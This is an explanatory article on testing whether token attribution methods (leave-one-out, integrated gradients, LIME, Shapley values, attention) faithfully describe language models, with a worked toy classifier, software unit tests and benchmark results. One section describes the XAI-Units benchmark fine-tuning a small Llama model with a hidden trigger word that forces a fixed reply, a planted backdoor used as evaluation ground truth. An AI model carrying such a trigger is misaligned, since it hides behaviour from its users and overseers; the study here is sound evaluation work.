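# Testing Whether Explanations of Language Models Are Faithful: Software Tests, Sanity Checks and Deletion Tests

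## What token scores claim, and what makes them faithful

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by scoring how important each part of the input was to that output. For a language model, the parts are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Users usually see the scores as a heat-map, with high-scoring tokens in stronger colours. Developers use these maps to check whether a model has learned an unwanted pattern from its training data, which makes sense only if the scores describe the model accurately. Researchers call this property faithfulness. It is hard to establish, partly because it is hard to say what a token score means.

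Evaluators usually test attributions on a sentiment classifier, which reads a film review, computes the probabilities of "positive" and "negative", and outputs the more probable class. Here x is the review and s(x) is the probability of the class the model chose, which the attribution explains. Evaluators keep the class fixed when they alter the text. If the model called the original review negative, s is still the probability of "negative", even for an altered review that the model would call positive.

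*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of the i-th part of the input to the prediction, relative to a reference input that represents the absence of information. The definition does not specify what "contribution" means, and the common methods define it differently.

### Seven ways to score a token

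The most direct method, leave-one-out, deletes a token and runs the model again:

score of token i = s(x) − s(x without token i)

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied this idea to sentiment models, but tracked the log-likelihood of the correct label rather than the predicted one. Some words had negative scores, meaning the model did better without them. One was "revelatory", in a negative review that called a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance".

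Leave-one-out needs a fresh run of the model for every token. Gradient methods are cheaper. A neural network turns each token into a vector of numbers, its embedding xᵢ, and the gradient ∇ᵢs(x) gives the rate at which the score changes as that vector moves a little in each direction. The gradient norm is simply the length of the gradient:

score of token i = ‖∇ᵢs(x)‖

A length cannot be negative, so this score measures how sensitive the output is to a token and leaves out whether the token counts for or against the class. Gradient times input restores the sign by taking the dot product with the embedding:

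score of token i = ∇ᵢs(x) · xᵢ

This amounts to a straight-line estimate of how far s would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero.

Straight-line estimates go wrong where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-variable function that rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so both gradient methods assign x a score of 0, even though x alone produced the change in output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input. For text, x′ might be all zeros or a row of mask tokens.

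score of token i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢs(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 along the second half. The average gradient is ½, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change. With several tokens, the scores always add up to s(x) − s(x′).

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to the inside of the model. The software makes many copies of the text with random tokens missing, runs the model on each copy z, and fits a linear formula g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ, where zᵢ is 1 if token i is present and 0 if it is absent. The fit minimises

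Σ π(z) · (s(z) − g(z))²

over all the copies. The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, and the coefficients wᵢ serve as the scores.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP family of attribution methods on them. Imagine adding the tokens one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much the model's score changes when token i arrives. The average of those changes is the Shapley value:

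φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of tokens that leave out i, and v(S) is the model's score when only the tokens in S are present. The factorial factor is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The token scores add up to the difference between the model's score on the full text and its score on the empty one. Since n tokens have 2ⁿ subsets, software has to approximate the sum unless the text is short.

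Attention weights are different in kind, because the model computes them for its own purposes. An attention layer mixes the vectors of different tokens in the proportions

αᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

where aᵢ is a learned measure of similarity between token i and a query vector. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so it is tempting to read them as shares of importance. But they are an intermediate step in the computation, and nothing in the formula measures an effect on the output.

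### One word at the top, middle and bottom

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) show how much these methods can disagree. They applied four of them to a classifier based on Google's language model BERT, using one sentence from SST2, a standard collection of film-review sentences. The gradient norm gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a score in between. A developer who suspects that the model associates certain names with a verdict could not tell from these four sets of scores whether the example supports the suspicion.

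Some of that disagreement may arise because some scores are signed and others are not. A token that pushes strongly against the predicted class can have both a large gradient norm and a strongly negative score, so it would rank first by gradient norm and last by signed score. This would not explain the integrated gradients result, though, because those scores are also signed and still place the word in the middle of the ranking.

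*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that leading methods often disagree about the same prediction, as they do for this sentence, and that practitioners have no principled way to resolve the disagreement. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say the median rank correlation between methods in the 2022 study was below 0.5. Methods still pick out different top tokens for decoder-only language models, the type behind today's chatbots, in the sentiment examples in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026).

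Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with gradient scores in recurrent networks, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was about 0.4 on film-review sentences and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. In one negative review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" and leave the output at 0.01. In a simpler network that averages word vectors, the correlation on the film-review sentences was 0.69, so the result depends on the model as well as on the method. The reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), objects that Jain and Wallace detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and treated each weight as independent.

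A low correlation with gradient or leave-one-out scores counts against attention only if those scores are right, and Jain and Wallace acknowledge that these scores are themselves insufficient for interpreting a neural network.

### A classifier small enough to check by hand

A toy example helps distinguish disagreement from error. Suppose a classifier assigns the following probabilities of "negative" to every subset of the words in the review "not good film".

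| Words present | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| not | 0.6 |
| good | 0.1 |
| film | 0.5 |
| not, good | 0.9 |
| not, film | 0.6 |
| good, film | 0.1 |
| not, good, film | 0.9 |

The model classifies the full review as negative, with s = 0.9. Leave-one-out compares the last row with the three above it. Removing "not" lowers the probability to 0.1, so "not" scores 0.8. Removing "good" lowers it to 0.6, so "good" scores 0.3. Removing "film" doesn't change it, so "film" scores 0.

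Adding "film" never changes the probability, so only the order of "not" and "good" matters for the Shapley values. In half of the orderings, "not" comes before "good" and raises the probability by 0.1, and "good" then raises it by 0.3. In the other half, "good" comes before "not" and lowers the probability by 0.4, and "not" then raises it by 0.8. Averaging each word's changes gives Shapley values of (0.1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.45 for "not" and (0.3 − 0.4)/2 = −0.05 for "good".

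| Word | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| not | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| good | 0.3 | −0.05 |
| film | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.1 | 0.4 |

So "good" counts towards "negative" under leave-one-out and slightly against it under Shapley values. Neither list contains a mistake. They differ in how they treat the effect of the two words together, which can be seen by rewriting the table as a rule. The probability starts at 0.5, rises by 0.1 if "not" is present, falls by 0.4 if "good" is present, and rises by a further 0.7 if both are. Deleting either word removes the 0.7, so leave-one-out credits all of it to each word. This is why its scores add up to 1.1 when the probability has risen by only 0.4. Shapley values split the 0.7 equally between the two words.

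The two lists measure different things. Leave-one-out scores show how much the verdict changes when each word is deleted on its own. By this measure, "good" supports the negative verdict, because "not film" is less negative than "not good film". Shapley values divide the rise from 0.5 to 0.9 among the words, and they also take into account contexts without "not", where "good" is praise.

LIME can produce either list. If all eight subsets carry equal weight, its linear fit gives 0.45, −0.05 and 0. If nearly all the weight is on the full review and its three one-word deletions, the coefficients approach 0.8, 0.3 and 0. The sign of the coefficient for "good" therefore depends on a setting for "closeness" that few users will look at.

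A single method can also give different scores depending on the reference input. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the product x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients give each variable ½ when the reference is (0, 0), but give x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1 when the reference is (1, 0). They call this disagreement without error, and think it is usually ill-posed to ask which explanation is correct.

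### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard vocabulary for judging explanations comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. A judge who is given such an explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may act on reasons that the model never used.

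*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) gives two extreme examples of explanations. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If one instead asked users which words they would rely on themselves and presented their answers as the explanation of the model, they would find it entirely convincing, even though it would have nothing to do with the model.

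An odd-looking heat-map can mean either that the model reasons oddly or that the method has misdescribed it. Ribeiro and colleagues found an example of the first. Their classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data, yet LIME highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with religion. The training data supported this explanation, since "Posting" occurred in 22% of the examples and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". A reviewer who judged the explanation by its plausibility would have rejected it and kept the flawed classifier.

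It is easy to mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. In its sample texts, the 2026 comparison on decoder-only models favours its own method for selecting "engrossing" and "never boring" in a positive review. A human reader would choose those words, but the selection alone doesn't show whether the model used them. Similarly, many people would find a negative score for "good" more natural than a positive one in the toy classifier, although the same eight numbers yield both.

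Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation approximates the model and so loses information, which means that it is always possible to find an input on which the two differ. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and want measures of when a method is faithful enough to be useful, either for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues had similarly said that, unless an explanation completely describes the model, it can usually be faithful only near one input.

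The toy classifier shows this. Adding the Shapley values of the words present to 0.5 gives the right answer for the full review, but it gives 0.95 for "not" alone, where the model gives 0.6, and 0.45 for "good" alone, where the model gives 0.1. Leave-one-out scores are right for every single deletion, but they imply a probability of 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 when "not" and "good" are both deleted. No other three scores would fit all eight rows, because "not" adds 0.1 without "good" and 0.8 with it, and a single score for "not" can't equal both.

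A definition of faithfulness therefore has to name the changes that the scores should predict. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does this explicitly, and observes that most earlier work defines the term informally or through particular tests. It counts an attribution as faithful for a given family of interventions if the scores predict the effects of those interventions within a stated tolerance, and if the model's training has prepared it for the altered inputs. Leave-one-out scores for the toy classifier meet the first condition perfectly for single deletions but fail it badly for double deletions.

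### Why nobody has the correct scores

People cannot supply a list of right answers for scoring an attribution method. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, if people understood the model well enough to judge its explanations, they would not need the explanations. Annotators can say which words ought to decide how a review is classified, but that is information about reviews, not about the model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes ground truth about the process that generated the data from ground truth about the features that influence the model. If a model has learned a spurious pattern, only the second kind describes it.

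Full knowledge of the model would not produce the list either. The table above contains everything there is to know about how the toy classifier treats these three words, yet it supports two sets of scores. As Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) put it in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, an attribution does not fix its own claim. Its accuracy is therefore undefined until someone states what the scores are meant to measure.

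Mathematical principles narrow the choice of scoring method but don't settle it. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assign the whole output to x₁, while Shapley values assign half to each variable. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective". They argued that integrated gradients are the only method of their type to satisfy certain axioms, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They instead offer four characterisations that rest on different sets of axioms. These support choosing integrated gradients only if the user wants those axioms to hold.

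Once the question is settled, a correct list of scores does exist. Leave-one-out scores, for example, correctly describe the effects of single deletions by construction. This is of limited use to an evaluator, because few people consult a heat-map to learn what deleting one word would do. They take it, as Jacovi and Goldberg do, as a claim about which parts of the input mattered more than others to the model's decision, which involves much more than the effect of any one deletion.

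Checking the broader claim in full is also infeasible for a real model. An SST2 sentence has about 20 tokens on average, which gives more than a million subsets, most of them strings that no one would write. When the output changes sharply on such a string, the reason may be that the missing words were important or that the remaining text is strange. Sundararajan and colleagues found that none of the empirical evaluations they could think of distinguished between artefacts of the altered input, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method.

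Evaluators have had to test faithfulness indirectly. One way is to derive a property that should hold if the scores describe the model, and check whether it does. For example, the scores should change when the model's learned weights change. Another is to make part of the answer known in advance, as Bastings and colleagues did by planting artificial cues in the training data. Before running either kind of test, an evaluator has to know that the software computes the intended scores, which can be checked against correct answers. For the toy classifier, a leave-one-out routine must return 0.8, 0.3 and 0.

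## First step: testing the explanation software

To turn the formula for a score into a coloured map on a screen, explanation software has to split the text into tokens, pick the class to explain, build a reference input, run the model (sometimes thousands of times) and match each score to the right word. A mistake in any of these steps usually produces a map that looks much like a correct one.

Software developers look for such mistakes with unit tests, which run one part of a program on its own and check the result. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that a unit test of an explanation component must be a user study, because the purpose of an explanation is to correct people's beliefs about a model. It is worth testing whether people learn anything from a heat-map, but a user study can't show whether a routine computes Shapley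 values correctly. For the toy classifier, a correct routine returns 0.45, −0.05 and 0, which a unit test can check without users.

### Repeatable scores

*An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a set of scores depends on the model, the input and the attribution method. If all three stay the same and the scores still change, the computation is numerically unstable. The usual cause is randomness. LIME samples random deletions, and most Shapley routines sample random orderings. The model's outputs may also vary randomly if dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, is still active. The getting-started guide for Meta's attribution library Captum (*Model Interpretability for PyTorch* on PyPI) therefore puts the model in evaluation mode and fixes the random seeds.

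The simplest test runs the method twice:

assert scores(review, seed = 1) = scores(review, seed = 1)

If this fails, either some source of randomness is not controlled by the seed or the first run has altered the model. The second fault can happen because some methods attach temporary code to the network's layers and have to remove it afterwards.

Passing means little, because a fixed seed reproduces the sampling error along with everything else. In the toy classifier, a single random ordering gives "not" a score of either 0.1 or 0.8, and never the correct 0.45. With 100 orderings the average comes close, but "good", whose true value is −0.05, still gets a positive score in about one run in 15. With 1,000 orderings this practically never happens. A more useful assertion therefore changes the seed and allows a tolerance:

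assert |score of "not" with seed 1 − score of "not" with seed 2| < 0.1

Sarpong and Commey recommend a similar check before reporting that two methods disagree. The evaluator should first confirm that both methods explain the same output and use the same reference, then measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget.

### The right score beside the right word

Language models rarely read exactly the words the user typed, because the tokeniser may split a rare word into pieces, add markers at the start and end, and pad short texts to a fixed length. Suppose the toy classifier's tokeniser adds start and end markers, which the model ignores. Leave-one-out then returns five scores: 0, 0.8, 0.3, 0 and 0. If the display code takes the first three, "not" gets 0, "good" gets 0.8 and "film" gets 0.3. The scores are correct but assigned to the wrong words. The map makes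 it look as if the model treats "good" as the main sign of a bad review, and a developer could easily mistake this for a discovery about the model.

To test the alignment, one can delete a word by hand and compare the result with the score on display:

assert score beside "good" = s("not good film") − s("not film") = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3

Other methods need a different check. The toy classifier's output doesn't depend on word order, so reordering the words to "film not good" should leave each word's score unchanged. This is a simple example of a metamorphic relation, a rule for how outputs should change when inputs change.

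Such problems come up in practice. In April 2024, a user asked on Captum's GitHub issue list whether padding tokens enter the scores for a BERT classifier. A month earlier, another user reported that the routine for language models could use its list of target tokens before assigning it a value.

### A model with known weights

The methods disagree about the toy classifier because "not" and "good" have a joint effect. Without that effect, the probability of "negative" would be a simple sum:

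s = 0.5 + 0.1 · not − 0.4 · good + 0 · film

Each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Leave-one-out, Shapley values, gradient times input and integrated gradients from a reference of zeros now give the same answer. LIME does too if its linear fit has no penalty on large coefficients.

assert scores = (0.1, −0.4, 0)

If the software explains the wrong class, all the signs flip. The gradient norm has no signs and should return 0.1, 0.4 and 0.

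Every input in this example equals 1, so a routine that omits the multiplication by the input still passes. A better test adds a feature with, say, weight 2, value 3 and reference value 1. The gradient is then 2, gradient times input is 6, and integrated gradients give 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. Because the three results differ, a routine that uses the wrong formula fails.

### Scores that add up

A linear model does not exercise the code that handles nonlinear layers, where many of the harder mistakes occur. Integrated gradients and Shapley values allow a second check, since their scores must add up to the change in output from the reference. For the toy classifier:

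assert 0.45 + (−0.05) + 0 = 0.9 − 0.5

The same assertion would wrongly reject leave-one-out, whose scores correctly add up to 1.1.

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and describe it as a sanity check. For integrated gradients, it shows whether the software has approximated the integral finely enough. One of their example functions rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. With a reference of 0 and an input of 2, five evenly spaced points, starting at the reference, fall at 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. The gradient is 1 at the first three and 0 at the other two, so the average gradient is 0.6 and the score is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, when it should be 1. With 25 points, the score is 1.04. Sundararajan and colleagues report that the method usually takes between 20 and 300 gradient calls.

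The check is especially useful for DeepLIFT, a faster method that also compares the input with a reference. DeepLIFT works backwards through the network, and at each nonlinear layer it replaces the gradient with the change in the layer's output divided by the change in its input. The software usually identifies nonlinear layers from a list. tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial from a software library for models of DNA, gives an example in which a layer is missing from that list. In a model that predicts where a protein binds, the scores missed the required total by between 0.66 and 1.40, but they still highlighted the DNA pattern that the protein is known to recognise. After the pattern was shortened, the faulty scores still highlighted it, while the corrected scores did not. tangermeme printed a warning about the sum, but Captum returned the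 same faulty scores without one.

The assertion needs a tolerance that allows for rounding errors but still catches real faults. In the tutorial, rounding errors were about 10⁻⁷ on a CPU and up to about 10⁻⁴ on a GPU, while a missing layer routinely produced gaps above 0.01. Computing in double precision separates the two causes because it shrinks rounding errors to about 10⁻¹⁶ but doesn't shrink the gaps from a missing layer. A large gap can also be a false alarm. Captum's built-in check reported gaps of 2.3 to 3.8 for correct scores because the user had applied a custom correction that the check did not allow for. According to the documentation in Captum's source code, the check is guaranteed only for the default calculation.

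Many wrong scores also pass the sum check, because different scores can have the same total. For example, 0.1 + 0.3 and 0.8 − 0.4 both equal 0.4. The misaligned scores pass if the code drops only a zero, and so do Shapley values estimated from a single random ordering. The sum check therefore can't replace the tests for alignment and sampling error.

### A token the model ignores

Nothing in the toy classifier depends on "film", which gives the last assertion:

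assert score of "film" = 0

This test detects scores that leak from one token to another and reference inputs that introduce their own effects. It is reliable only if the developer has built the model to ignore the token. A word that never occurred in the training data doesn't qualify, because its embedding may still hold its random initial values, which can affect the output.

Attention weights fail the test even when the code is perfect, since they are always positive. Similarly, Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, so a test that demanded equal scores would reject a correct implementation. The assertions have to follow from the definition of the method:

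| Method | Scores for the linear model | Must add up to the output difference | Must give an ignored token 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.1, −0.4, 0 | no | yes |
| Gradient norm | 0.1, 0.4, 0 | no | yes |
| Gradient times input | 0.1, −0.4, 0 | no | yes |
| Integrated gradients | 0.1, −0.4, 0 | yes | yes |
| LIME | 0.1, −0.4, 0 | no | approximately |
| Shapley values | 0.1, −0.4, 0 | yes | yes |
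| Attention weights | no fixed answer | no | no |

### XAI-Units and the error in Captum

XAI-Units, an open-source benchmark from 2025, applies this approach to more kinds of behaviour. Its developers set the weights of small neural networks by hand, so that each computes a known formula, and paired each network with synthetic data. One network computes a weighted sum. In others, one feature cancels another or changes the other's weight, a feature matters when its value is zero, or the output follows a logical AND or OR. Because each network isolates one behaviour, a bad result suggests a likely cause. The developers ran six methods from Captum, one in two versions, on 1,000 examples per test, and repeated the experiment five times. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data for comparison.

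The benchmark's main success was exposing an error in Captum's version of DeepLIFT. The test uses a classifier with some "common" features, which add the same amount to the logit, or raw score, of every class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities using only the differences between the logits, so common features cannot affect the probabilities and an explanation should give them a score of 0. The mask error is the average squared score the explanation gives these features.

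| What DeepLIFT explained | Mask error |
|---|---|
| Probabilities (Captum's default code) | 62.9 |
| Logits | 0.991 |
| Logits, with normalisation | 0.000 |

The DeepLIFT paper suggests explaining the logits and then normalising each feature's contributions by subtracting the feature's average contribution over all classes from each one. If a feature adds 1 to every logit, its normalised contribution to each class is 1 − 1 = 0. Captum's code mistakenly normalised when it explained probabilities and not when it explained logits.

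Revealing this required the handcrafted network, because on trained networks the default code had a mask error of only 0.002.

The sum check had pointed to the same piece of code years earlier. Lightrun's *Large DeepLift delta with BERT explicit softmax init* reproduces a report from a user who had rewritten BERT so that Captum would apply its softmax rule. With that change, the gap between the sum of the scores and the required total went from −1.9 to −12,386,754 on the same inputs. In December 2020, one of Captum's developers tried a much smaller model and found that the scores added up to the required total only if the software treated softmax like any other nonlinear layer. Captum's current code treats softmax this way and no longer includes the normalisation step.

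Updating a library can also introduce new errors. According to a bug report on GitHub, DeepLIFT's rule for layers that keep only the largest value in a group began using only the first part of the gradient after a change between versions 0.5.0 and 0.6.0 of Captum. Developers should therefore rerun the tests after upgrading the library.

Comparing two libraries is another way to find faults. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026) reports such a comparison for a network that classifies heart recordings. Four methods gave identical scores in different software packages once the settings matched, but integrated gradients gave noticeably different scores in the libraries Captum and Zennit. The difference alone does not show which library is faulty, or whether either is. A sensible next step would be to check whether each set of scores adds up to the correct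 total, although both sets could pass if the libraries used different references.

### Where the expected scores come from

The other XAI-Units results need more careful reading. This table gives the average squared difference between each method's scores and the expected scores on three of the handcrafted networks. KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling are two ways of estimating Shapley values. Lasso is a form of regression that pulls coefficients towards zero.

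| Method | Weighted sum | One feature cancels another | One feature changes another's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 |
| LIME (linear regression) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 |
| LIME (lasso) | 0.005 | 0.092 | 0.090 |

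KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same quantity, so the large gap between them in the cancellation test suggests that KernelSHAP's estimate was poor. A developer could check this by giving KernelSHAP more samples. The three gradient-based methods have a different problem in that test. The developers think the conflict drives the gradients inside the handcrafted network to zero, so both features score 0.

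In the last column, even a flawless Shapley routine gets a positive error because of how XAI-Units obtains its expected scores. It uses ablation, setting features to a reference value, usually zero, and recording how far the output falls. Suppose a feature has weight 1 when a switch is off and weight 3 when it is on. With the feature at 1 and the switch on, the output is 3. XAI-Units resets the feature first, which lowers the output from 3 to 0, and then the switch, which changes nothing. The expected scores are 3 for the feature and 0 for the switch. Resetting the switch first would lower the output from 3 to 1, and resetting the feature would then lower it to 0, which gives 1 for the feature and 2 for the switch. Shapley values average the two orders, so they are 2 for the feature and 1 for the switch instead of the expected 3 and 0.

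In the cancellation test, XAI-Units resets the cancelling feature first. The developers chose an order for each test, and the order can greatly change a feature's score. In the toy classifier, "good" gets 0.3 in one order and −0.4 in the other. An expected value based on either order would assume one definition of importance and give lower scores to methods that use another. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) makes the related point that methods measure different things depending on the choice of reference.

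The normalisation error in DeepLIFT does not depend on the order in which features are removed, because a feature that cannot change the probabilities should score 0 in any order.

### A language model that responds to one word

Nobody can set the weights of a large language model by hand, so XAI-Units trained the behaviour into Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. The model was taught to answer any prompt containing the word "Bumfuzzle" with a single Chinese character and to respond to other prompts as before. XAI-Units also trained a "deterministic" version more aggressively on the trigger word. An explanation of the Chinese character should give all its positive scores to the tokens of "Bumfuzzle", which results in a mask ratio of 1. Feature ablation in this table is the same as leave-one-out.

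| Method | Ordinary version | Deterministic version |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

On the deterministic version, the perfect score for feature ablation is close to guaranteed, because the training made the reply depend on whether the trigger word is present, and ablation measures that dependence. The low score for integrated gradients is more informative, because the trigger word should matter to this reply on any reasonable definition. The developers suggest that the score may be low because the straight line from the reference to the input passes through points that correspond to no token. The two estimates of Shapley values again differ widely, at 0.669 and 0.135, but the developers ran Shapley sampling on only 100 prompts because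 it was so slow, compared with 1,000 for the other methods.

The results on the ordinary version are harder to explain. The developers say they optimised the deterministic version to respond more reliably, which suggests that the ordinary one sometimes misses the trigger. But their appendix reports that both versions responded to it correctly 100% of the time. The two versions differ there in general ability. On a set of school mathematics problems, the deterministic version got 8.0% right, while the ordinary version and the original Llama each got about half of them right.

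The tokeniser may split "Bumfuzzle" into several pieces, and the ordinary version may still recognise the word when one piece is missing, in which case deleting single tokens would have little effect. Until someone tests this by deleting the whole word at once, scores below 0.08 could reflect the methods, the choice of tokens as units or something unexpected in the model. Researchers who plant shortcuts in real datasets face the same difficulty, because they also rely on training to create the behaviour. Developers of the handcrafted networks can rule out something unexpected in the model because they know what every weight does.

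XAI-Units does not claim to offer a definitive ranking, and it accepts that results on handcrafted networks may not carry over to real ones. It argues that only synthetic models guarantee the expected behaviour. This is a good reason to use such networks to find errors in code, but a weaker reason to choose a method for a language model based on its score.

### Compare-xAI

Tests can avoid some of the trouble with exact answers by checking only for patterns. In *Compare-xAI*, Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2022) gathered more than 22 functional tests from the literature and applied them to more than 16 explanation methods. Each test consists of a dataset, a model and an assertion, for example that two features with identical roles should get equal scores. The tests cover properties such as fidelity to the model, stability under small changes, and resistance to deliberate manipulation.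 Belaid and colleagues leave out any test for which two opposite explanations could both be correct. For the toy classifier, they could require "not" to have the highest score, which holds for both leave-one-out and Shapley values, but they could not require "good" to score higher than "film", which holds only for leave-one-out.

A test that checks only for an expected pattern can still rest on a doubtful assumption about the model. One test uses images of handwritten digits whose edge pixels are always black, and it requires the explanation method to show that the network ignores those pixels. If black is represented as zero, however, the training data provide no signal to change the random initial weights attached to them. Those weights don't affect the output for a normal image, but a plain gradient can still correctly give the edge pixels a nonzero score.

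Functional tests run the whole method, so a failure does not show which part of the code caused it. Belaid and colleagues also run each test only once, with default settings and no fixed seed, to imitate the way many data scientists use these tools. Poor default settings can lower a method's score even if its code is correct. No method passed all the tests. The tests check users' requirements rather than internal parts of the program, so they are close to acceptance tests, which check whether a finished system does what its users ask.

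## Why passing acceptance tests does not show faithfulness

Agile Alliance, an organisation that promotes a widely used style of software development, defines an acceptance test as a formal description of how a product should behave, usually in the form of an example. The result is generally a pass or a fail. For an explanation tool, a product team might write:

in the review "not good film", the word "not" must have the highest score

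We call the toy classifier from the earlier sections Model A. Leave-one-out and Shapley values both rank "not" first for it, so both methods pass.

### What acceptance tests are good for

A test like this replaces a vague wish ("the heat-map should make sense") with a requirement that developers and users can read and argue about before anyone writes code. Agile Alliance describes such a requirement as a contract between customers and developers. Leave-one-out needs only four runs of the model for this review, so the team can also repeat the test after every change to the software.

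Repeating a test catches regressions, which are faults in something that used to work. This test would fail on its first run with the previous section's misaligned display code, which put the highest score beside "good".

Agile Alliance reports that many teams find automated acceptance tests laborious to write, and that some tests break after harmless changes. For example, a new tokeniser that splits words differently could break a heat-map test. Agile Alliance also notes that a failed test suggests a defect but does not prove one.

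Standards bodies now recommend software-style testing for AI. ISO (2025), the international standards organisation, has published a specification for applying its software-testing standards to AI systems. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certifies software testers, gives sample acceptance criteria in its *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026). One criterion requires an explainability tool for a model in a nuclear power plant's control system to map all the relationships between inputs and outputs with an average accuracy of at least 99.9%.

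To calculate that accuracy, a tester needs a list of the correct relationships. If the list comes from running the model, the criterion measures how well the tool describes the model. A list from engineers who know how reactors work would instead test whether the tool agrees with the engineers, though the 99.9% figure would look just as strict.

### Model B and the word list

In software testing, a "test oracle" is whatever separates correct from incorrect behaviour. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. They define both properties relative to an imaginary oracle that is always right, and point out that nobody can know its answers except in the most trivial cases. When testers have no automatic oracle, they rely on a person's judgment.

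In the acceptance test above, the oracle is somebody's belief that "not" decides the verdict on "not good film". That belief is right for Model A. Now take a second classifier, Model B, which gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 whenever the word "film" is present and 0.5 otherwise:

s = 0.5 + 0.4 · film

A model might learn such a rule from training data in which most reviews containing "film" happened to be negative. Models A and B both return 0.9 on the full review, so nobody could use this output to tell them apart.

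Deleting "film" lowers Model B's probability from 0.9 to 0.5, and deleting either of the other words changes nothing. Leave-one-out therefore scores "film" 0.4 and the other words 0. Shapley values are the same because the words have no joint effect, and so are LIME's coefficients if LIME is fitted without a penalty on large coefficients. These methods can disagree about Model A, but the right answer for Model B is unusually clear, and all three methods fail the acceptance test even though they give that answer.

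A simple program can pass the acceptance tests without running the model. It assigns 1 to every word on a list of negations ("not", "never", "no") and 0 to every other word.

| Explanation of Model B | not | good | film | "not" ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | fail |
| Shapley values | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | fail |
| Word list | 1 | 0 | 0 | pass |

The test is therefore neither sound nor complete for Model B. A team that relied on it would discard the methods that revealed the flaw and adopt a program that hides it. The team could then release a classifier that gives "good film" a 0.9 probability of being negative.

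Adding more cases of the same kind doesn't help. Let e(x) be the answer a person writes down after reading the text x. A program that returns e(x) passes every such test for every model. A faithful explanation must also depend on the model f, so it has the form E(f, x). The correct top word for the same review differs between models A and B, so any program that ignores the model is wrong about at least one of them. Showing the person the model's output first makes no difference here, because both models output 0.9.

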